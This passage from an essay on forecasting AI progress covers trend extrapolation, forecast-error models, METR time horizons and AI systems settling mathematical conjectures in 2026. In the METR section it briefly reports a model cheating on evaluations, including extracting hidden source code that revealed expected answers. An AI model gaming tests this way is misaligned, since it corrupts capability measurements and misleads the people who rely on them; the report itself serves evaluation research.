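The precautionary inference is better, but it needs two more premises: that preparation takes a long time, and that being late would be much worse than being early. Suppose that preparation takes fifteen years and the transition has a half-life of fifty years. People who start now have an 81% chance of finishing before the transition. If they wait for an unmistakable sign that appears only two years before it, they will not finish in time. Ord similarly thinks the doubts of eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology,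 "but not to bet our lives against it".

This reasoning doesn't make an early transition more likely. In the example, the chance of a transition within fifteen years is 19% whether or not anyone prepares. The reasoning also doesn't justify every early precaution. If the decisive idea is still unknown, some of the work may turn out to suit the wrong kind of machine, and there is a good case for delaying expensive measures that depend heavily on the machine's design.

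## How far technological trends can be extended

The cost or performance of a technology may follow a regular path for decades, even if nobody can foresee a decisive idea. The error range on von Foerster's doomsday date left out the risk that his equation would stop applying. Researchers can estimate how large that risk usually is by making many forecasts from old data and checking them against what happened next.

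### Testing forecasts on old data

Roodman tested his model of world output by hindcasting, which means fitting a model to earlier data and checking its predictions against later data that are already known. A formula can fit the past well and still fail this test.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran it on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six formulas. In the three simplest, the cost of a unit depends on one of the following:

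- Time. The cost falls by a constant percentage each year, which is Moore's law in a general form.
- Total production to date. The cost falls by a constant percentage whenever that total doubles. This is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aeroplanes.
- Production in the current year. The cost falls as output rises, because of economies of scale. This is Goddard's law.

The other three combined these formulas or added a delay. One combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as good.

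The two laws performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose that total production doubles every three years and that each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 20% every three years, so both laws predict the same decline. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test, also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

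If production stopped growing exponentially, Moore's law would still predict the same yearly fall in cost, whereas Wright's law would predict a slowdown. Nagy and colleagues had few cases of falling production, so their results mostly describe trends whose inputs kept growing. AI's inputs have also kept growing so far, and we can't use hindcasts to estimate how much of the AI trend would continue if they stopped.

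Forecasts further into the future were also less accurate. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly, by about 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error grows from a factor of two after eleven years to a factor of about five after twenty-one. These ranges show typical errors, so the real cost could easily fall outside them.

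### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why distant forecasts are so uncertain. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, which means that it moves by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, which is negative when the cost is falling, and n is the shock, with a typical size K. Shocks accumulate in this model, so if a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 15% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 15% too.

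Suppose that a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. The estimated drift differs from the true one, and this mistake repeats every year. New shocks also arrive. If μ̂ is the estimate, the error is

E = τ(μ − μ̂) + n₁ + n₂ + … + n_τ

Each shock has variance K². The estimated drift averages m past shocks, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies the variance by τ². The τ future shocks add a variance of τK². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add up:

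Var(E) = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five years of changes and a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 5 = 10, so the typical error is the square root of 10, or about 3.2, times K. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the bracket is 20 + 80 = 100 and the typical error is 10K. With thirty-three years of changes, the twenty-year error would be only about 5.7K. The first term comes from chance, which no amount of past data can remove. The second comes from having too little data, and it exceeds the first when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

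Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They made more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on six years of cost data. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they allowed for such runs, the errors the model implied matched the actual ones at almost every horizon. At the longest horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast.

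This is better evidence than a curve that fits the past, because the errors include the effects of any breaks in trend. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known to leave it out, so the published errors are probably too small for a young technology.

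Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so rapid progress doesn't make it much easier to predict when a technology will reach a given level. Across the 53 technologies, a typical shock equalled roughly three-quarters of a year's progress, plus a small constant. This formula gives a rough error for dates as well as costs. If a forecaster has ten years of data on a fast-improving technology and predicts when it will reach a level ten years ahead on the trend, the formula implies a typical error of four or five years, allowing for runs of good and bad years.

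### A forecast for solar panels

The price of a solar panel fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a drop by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and Lafond used the 33 yearly changes up to 2013 to forecast the price until 2030. The drift was −0.10, roughly a 10% fall each year, and the typical shock was 0.15. Their full formula gives the following prices in 2013 dollars.

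| Year | Median forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Although the cost of solar panels had fallen for decades, the forecast gives a 5% chance that they will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. The trend should lower the logarithm of the price by 1.7 over those seventeen years, but the typical forecast error by 2030 is 1.03, so an upward error 1.65 times that size would cancel the expected fall.

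Since then, prices have fallen much faster than the median forecast. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.075 in 2013 dollars. A glut had pushed prices down, and export prices may not be exactly comparable with the older series. The price was still inside the forecast's 95% range, near the lower edge, so it was consistent with the probabilistic forecast. But the median path does not reach $0.075 until about 2037, so anyone who used it to predict when panels would become this cheap would have been about thirteen years late.

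### How often trends break

A random walk describes ordinary good and bad years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for much larger jumps. It measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 units five years later, it has made a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

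AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, or jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 equalled at least a century of progress, but only 14 of the 39 were robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show a real departure from it. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

The 32% is probably too high for trends in general, because the researchers chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* lists 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have big discontinuities. It estimates that about four of those 12, or 8% of the 50, would prove large and robust on closer inspection, and adds that even this may be too many. AI Impacts' own trends averaged 0.001 such jumps a year, which would give a single trend about a 1% chance of one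 in a decade.

Nuclear weapons were an extreme case of a break from a technological trend. They released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that AI Impacts counted the jump as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of messages by more than 2,000 years of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs, however, never jumped by even ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

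Whether a trend makes large jumps seems to depend on what it measures. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as features of products, such as the size of ships, and 11 of those had a jump equal to a century or more of progress. Another six measured roughly how well a product did its job, and none of them had such a jump. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because an engineer can push one feature far ahead by sacrificing others, which is harder to do with overall usefulness.

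Whether a technology departs from its trend also depends on the curve used. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships had eleven discontinuities compared with straight or exponential trends, but none compared with a hyperbolic one. An apparent jump can therefore mean that the forecaster chose the wrong curve.

Some trends also changed speed. Book production in Western Europe had doubled every 104 years, but shortly after the invention of printing it was doubling every 43 years. The highest recorded temperature for superconductivity had risen by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Such changes may matter more than a single jump for forecasting the transition, since the intelligence explosion is supposed to be a lasting acceleration.

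### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend line for AI uses the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. METR gives AI models software and research tasks that a program can score automatically, and measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as

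p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as t increases. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. For an 80% chance, (t/H)^b must be a quarter. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks in METR's collection that take a person about 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for 12 hours.

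In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from 228 tasks. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. All three rates come from the same estimates and differ only because the fits start in different years.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would reach a working month after about 11 months, in January 2027. With a doubling time of 131 days it would take 16 months, and with 196 days about 25 months, until early 2028.

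Farmer and Lafond's results favour the longest window, because their errors fell as they used more data. But a long window works only if the underlying drift stays the same, and the shorter windows suggest that progress in AI sped up. Relying on the shorter windows is also risky. With two years of data and a forecast five years ahead, τ in the formula is 5 and τ²/m is 12.5, so most of the variance comes from the uncertain slope.

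The slope also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

An early test favoured faster growth. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that in mid-January she had forecast a best horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she had raised her forecast in case progress had accelerated. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. If the horizon then doubled only every 196 days, it would be about 38 hours by the end of December. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

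### Where the measurements run out

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. A model's horizon is easy to estimate when the model succeeds at many short tasks and fails at many long ones, but without enough failures it is hard to set an upper limit. METR's collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

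This uncertainty affects the forecast date as much as the doubling time does. Starting from 66 hours and doubling every 89 days, models would reach a time horizon of one working month after four months. Starting from 5.3 hours and doubling every 196 days, they would take 32 months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact, and quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

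According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A working month is ten times that long. Even if a model reached a one-month time horizon exactly when the trend predicts, METR could not confirm it without harder tasks.

Models can also cheat. METR (2026) found in June that the horizon it measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether it counted runs with cheating as failures or left them out. It had detected more cheating from that model than from any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

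The problem persists in newer work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest tests of public models and concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Some critics think METR's trend line measures the wrong thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's tasks rarely require working with others, using scarce resources carefully or avoiding serious mistakes, as METR acknowledges. Real work often involves all three. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's trend line with data on how OpenAI's staff used AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected.

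Both trends can be real, since AI may improve faster at tasks that are easy to check than at messier work. But a forecaster who extends METR's line to predict when research will be automated is relying on the faster trend, and automating research may depend on the slower one.

### Smooth indices and sudden scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, has risen quite steadily. Epoch AI scored the best model at 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch measured since September 2024.

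Scores on a single test can move very differently. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.5%. By late July the best score was 30.2%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day when it used software features that OpenAI had designed, though ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure.

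Arithmetic explains part of this contrast. When a model's success rate rises from 0.5% to 30.2%, its odds of success grow roughly 86-fold, from 1 to 199 to about 1 to 2.3. Over four months, this means the odds about tripled each month on average. They nearly tripled each month again from July to September. A steady improvement in the odds can therefore appear as almost no change in the success rate, then a sudden leap, and finally a plateau near 100%. An index that combines easy and hard tests smooths this out, because success rates on different tests rise steeply at different times.

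This regularity would not have helped anyone in March, when a forecaster had only one score, close to zero, and could not estimate the slope. It also rests on only three scores, from two companies' models.

A smooth public index can also hide a change of pace inside a company. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented a study with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index of tests that the company uses. METR's overall estimate was roughly a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

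The evidence for a lasting acceleration depends largely on unreleased models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that were better than any public one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that 2026 brought a single step up and no lasting change of speed, but he considers that argument untenable once the internal models are included.

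If METR is right, someone who extended Anthropic's trend in October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the next year's progress. But the comparison depends on the earlier period, 2023 to 2025, when METR noted that progress may have been unusually slow. Its index also covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Outsiders can't fully examine the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

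A lasting change of speed could transform AI without producing a large discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. At one doubling every 196 days, ten years of progress would be almost nineteen doublings. A jump of that size would raise METR's time horizon from 12 hours to more than 2,000 working years, yet AI Impacts would class it as only a moderate discontinuity. The historical rarity of jumps equal to a century of progress is therefore weak evidence against a rapid transition.

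### The threshold problem

Even if a trend holds perfectly, a forecaster must still know what level on it would bring about the transition. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses perplexity as an example. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Researchers can extend a line of falling perplexity, but they can't work out from it how well a future model will play chess without building the model and letting it play.

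Time horizons are easier to interpret, since people know roughly what a day's or a month's work involves. Yet forecasters disagree about how many months are enough, and sometimes change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, cut the horizon his forecast requires from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about five months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or about ten months if it doubles every 196 days.

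As with Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, exponential growth means that even a large error in the target changes the forecast date fairly little. If the right horizon is somewhere between a month and three years, the date moves by 15 months at the fastest of METR's three rates and by 33 months at the slowest. That range is tolerable for forecasting the decade but not the year.

But the calculation assumes that reaching some level on the trend line is enough for a model to do AI research. If that research also depends on choosing worthwhile problems or judging ambiguous results, a model could complete year-long programming tasks and still be unable to run a laboratory. No threshold on the line would then give the right date, because the line does not measure the missing ability.

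A more hopeful argument is that capabilities are easier to forecast than the techniques that deliver them. AI Impacts found that the capacity of transatlantic cables never jumped by as much as ten years' progress at the earlier rate between 1956 and 2018, although engineers switched from copper to optical fibre in that period. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition competition in 2012 and helped start the present boom in AI, did not produce a jump of that size either, though AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. Someone could have predicted roughly how cables or image recognition would improve without foreseeing either invention. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts likewise relied on costs alone, without considering how engineers would reduce them.

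Extending a trend works when people already have one way of doing something and find better ones before the old way runs out. It failed for explosives, because the record of chemical bombs gave no hint of nuclear ones. It is also of little use for abilities that no machine yet has. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone in 2013 might have predicted speech-recognition scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. If a singularity depends on an ability that machines still lack, forecasters will have no trend to extend until machines begin to acquire it.

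## Whether the date of a discovery can be estimated: mathematical conjectures

When there is no trend to extend, a forecaster can look at how long similar discoveries took. Mathematics has some of the best records for this. A conjecture is a statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved. Until 2026, the waits for a proof or disproof were long and looked fairly random. AI systems then began to settle famous conjectures within months of each other, so forecasters can now also use mathematics to check how well past waiting times predict new ones when AI systems work on the problems.

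### Hilbert's three problems

According to a well-known story, the mathematician David Hilbert predicted in a 1919 lecture how long three problems would remain unsolved. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. He thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But he said that nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

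Rodion Kuzmin proved the statement about 2^√2 in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. The Riemann hypothesis remained open until November 2026, so the three problems were settled in the reverse of the order Hilbert predicted.

The story comes from the recollections of one of his listeners, Carl Ludwig Siegel, and nobody can check the exact words. It is also only weak evidence that experts do worse than chance. A random ranking of three problems is exactly reversed one time in six, and people retell this story because the ranking was so wrong.

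Hilbert seems to have judged each problem by how well the methods of 1919 were working on it. Number theorists had recently made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had a promising approach to 2^√2. Alexander Gelfond found a new method in 1929, and Kuzmin extended it within a year. Hilbert was right about the difficulty of Fermat's Last Theorem. When asked why he had never attempted it, he said he would need three years of study first and, according to Scientific American, explained, "I haven't that much time to squander on probable failure." Experts can often tell that a problem is beyond present methods, but not how soon somebody will find better ones.

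### A rate for conjectures in general

Forecasters can avoid judging individual problems by studying many of them together. Researchers at AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians posed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports the result in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*.

The main difficulty is that many conjectures are still open, and averaging only the solved ones leaves out the longest waits. Researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts every case for as long as it has been observed. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

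Suppose mathematicians have resolved three of five conjectures, after 10, 30 and 80 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 50 years. At year 10, they resolve one of the five, so the estimated share still open is 4/5. Only three conjectures are left to observe at year 30, because one has already been resolved and another is just 20 years old. Mathematicians resolve one of these three, and the share drops to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. At year 80 they resolve the last conjecture left to observe, and the share drops to zero. The estimated median wait is therefore 80 years, compared with 30 for the resolved conjectures alone.

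The example also shows a weakness, since everything after year 50 depends on a single conjecture. Bergal's curve likewise reaches zero at its last point, 750 years. She left that point out when fitting a formula because the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the other points closely.

A half-life of 117 years means a hazard rate of 0.693/117, or about 0.59% a year. At that rate, the chance that mathematicians resolve a given conjecture within ten years is 5.8%. Of a hundred open conjectures, we should expect them to resolve about six in a decade, and any number from two to ten would be unsurprising.

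This forecast is useful to a foundation that funds a hundred projects, but nearly useless to anyone who cares about one problem, because it gives every conjecture the same rate. For a single conjecture, the middle 90% of waits runs from about 9 years to about 500. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for 167 years, and on these figures more than a third of conjectures would stay open that long.

The seven Millennium Prize problems, chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, allow a rough check of the 0.59% annual rate. At that rate, each problem had about a 14% chance of being solved within 26 years, so about one solution was expected among the seven. Until September 2026, only one had been solved, the Poincaré conjecture, by Grigori Perelman. This supports the estimate, although a single success would also have been consistent with half or double the rate.

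Bergal warns that Wikipedia's list is probably biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it has been solved, which would make waits look too short. They may also remember hard conjectures more than easy ones, which would make waits look too long. Conjectures proved within a week are rarely recorded. The half-life is therefore an estimate for famous conjectures, and nobody knows how much it would change with a fairer sample.

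### Why the rate may not be constant

A dispute in *New Scientist* prompted a more sceptical analysis. In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used how long 18 solved problems had taken to solve to estimate a 50% chance of a solution to "P versus NP" by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems. Another critic argued that the method assumed unchanging conditions, although there were now many more mathematicians with better tools.

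Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, made the same kind of estimate using 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 were solved and 84 open. A constant rate of 1% a year described most of them reasonably well. That rate gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69, whereas Bergal's gives an average of 169 years. Of a hundred conjectures, one would expect nine or ten to be solved in a decade at Hisano and Sornette's rate and six at Bergal's, even though both rates come from much the same source.

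They agree with Bergal that the waits look roughly exponential, but they doubt that this means much. Mathematicians have posed about 2% more conjectures each year since 1850, close to the growth rate of the world's population. Most conjectures are therefore young, and the young ones that have already been solved must have had short waits.

This can distort the record badly. If the number of new conjectures grows at a rate a, and f(τ) is the true distribution of waits, then the waits among solved conjectures follow

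P(τ) = C e^(−aτ) f(τ)

where C is a constant. With a true rate of 1% a year and growth of 2%, the observed waits decline at 3% a year. Their average is 33 years, when the true average is 100. Anyone who looked only at solved problems would think that conjectures last a third as long as they really do.

Hisano and Sornette also tried three other distributions but could not distinguish them from the exponential with their data. They found signs that many conjectures with waits of up to a few decades were missing from Wikipedia. Overall, they concluded that conditions had changed too much, and the data were too few, for a meaningful answer.

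They still offered a best guess for P versus NP, a 41% chance of a solution by 2024, which seems to contain a mistake. Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971, and 41% is the chance of a solution within the 53 years from then to 2024 if the annual chance is 1%. But by 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. At a constant rate, the chance for the remaining twelve was only 11%, and growth in the number of mathematicians would add a point or two. The problem was still unsolved at the end of 2024, as one would expect from the corrected figure, though a single failure is not strong evidence against 41% or 50%.

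### Carrying the rate over to AI

Bergal suggests that these waits may help form a prior, or starting estimate, for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical problems. Tom Davidson developed the idea much further in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what probability of AGI someone should assign if they knew when research began and how much effort had gone into it, but nothing about how well it was going.

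One estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year after n years without success. But if AI research began in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is too optimistic for such an ambitious technology.

Davidson therefore let the first-year chance p vary, and used several reference classes to choose it. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years becomes

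P = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets p at 1/2, while Bergal's rate for conjectures gives a p of about 1/170. Assuming AGI had not arrived by 2026, 70 years had passed without it. The chance of it arriving in the following ten years is then 10/249, or 4%, using Bergal's rate, and 10/81, or 12%, using Laplace's rule. Davidson's central estimate, which combined several ways of counting effort, was about 8% by 2036.

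As with Hanson's growth modes, the answer depends heavily on the unit, here years or research effort. If research effort doubles every decade, the next decade will contain as much of it as all the earlier ones together. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of about 50% when applied to small units of effort, compared with 12% when applied to years, even though the evidence about AI is the same.

Conjectures are also a poor analogue for AGI, which has no agreed definition and may come from many improvements rather than one decisive result. Davidson meant his estimate only as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence. By 2026 there was so much evidence about AI's abilities that the starting point hardly mattered.

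### A planet predicted for May 2011

Some discoveries do follow a trend. In 2010 Arbesman and the astronomer Gregory Laughlin published *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet with a Mass Similar to Earth*. They scored known planets around other stars from 0 to 1 on how suitable their mass and temperature were for life. The best scores had risen as astronomers' instruments improved. They extended this trend and predicted that astronomers would announce the first Earth-like planet in the first half of 2011, most likely in early May.

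The outcome depends on what counts as Earth-like. In September 2010, astronomers announced Gliese 581g, a planet of at least three times the Earth's mass at a suitable distance from its star, but later studies attributed the signal to the star. In 2014 another team reported Kepler-186f, which is only about 10% wider than the Earth and may be cool enough for liquid water, though nobody could measure its mass. In 2016 came Proxima Centauri b, which has at least 1.3 times the Earth's mass.

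The forecast was therefore about three to five years late by the stricter standards, but still far more precise than any the conjecture data could provide. The planets already existed, there turned out to be many of them, and astronomers needed better instruments more than a new idea. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture has no comparable way to measure how close the proof is.

### The Erdős problems

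The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, often with a cash prize, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website. The problems vary widely in difficulty and mostly belong to areas where language models do well, such as number theory and combinatorics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI companies soon treated the list as a test for their models.

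Early claims were unreliable. On Christmas Day 2025, two enthusiasts announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333, but within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977. In January they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported new solutions to four of 700 problems and forgotten solutions to nine others.

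In May a second DeepMind team reported that its best AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems by itself, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost of each attempt, then at $300 each, for example, trying all 353 would cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary, but paying for an attempt does not guarantee a solution, and only about one attempt in forty succeeded.

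Nine solutions was not an extraordinary number. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI contributed much, Bloom changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, although some of these solutions were years old. Many Erdős problems had received little attention, so they were probably easier than the famous conjectures listed on Wikipedia. More importantly, people could now pay for a search through hundreds of problems without finding an expert interested in each one.

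OpenAI's result on the unit distance problem was much harder to dismiss. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, where Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. Other mathematicians improved the result within weeks.

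### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to the second Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed going to infinity in a finite time. According to the proof, it can.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Nearly 100 AI agents first spent about 50 hours on a simpler set of equations. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every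 step. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports an estimate that computing and electricity cost at least $10 million.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally believed the proof was correct but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

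Some mathematicians also found the result less satisfying because the proof adds a specially designed external force to the fluid, according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*. The official problem permits such a force, but the more natural question is whether a fluid can break down without one. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that it can. Nobody outside their team had checked it yet, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

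Between these two announcements, OpenAI released far more results. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts published on 6 October, each solving a well-known and important open problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, but The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that those without one could contain errors. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would need about 122,000 open conjectures to resolve 722 in a year. Most of the 722 were surely less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia, so the comparison exaggerates the change, though only an enormous exaggeration could account for all of it.

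On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. It released the models' output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another Millennium problem. OpenAI withheld that 1,147-page proof while five physicists examined it, so outsiders could not assess the claim.

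The Riemann hypothesis has been verified much more thoroughly than any of these. On 20 November Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. An error could survive only if all of these checkers shared a flaw or the experts had misread the statement.

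But nobody yet understands the whole proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, describes the proof as formally verified and predicts that understanding it will be an arduous struggle. It refers only to "claims" that somebody has settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that the institute's president told the BBC the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. It adds that researchers had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in Alpöge's.

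If both results stand, two of the six remaining Millennium problems were solved in one year. If each problem independently had a constant 0.59% chance of being solved each year, the chance of two or more solutions in a given year would be about 1 in 2,000. That rate closely matched the first quarter of the century, but it almost certainly no longer applies.

### What people predicted beforehand

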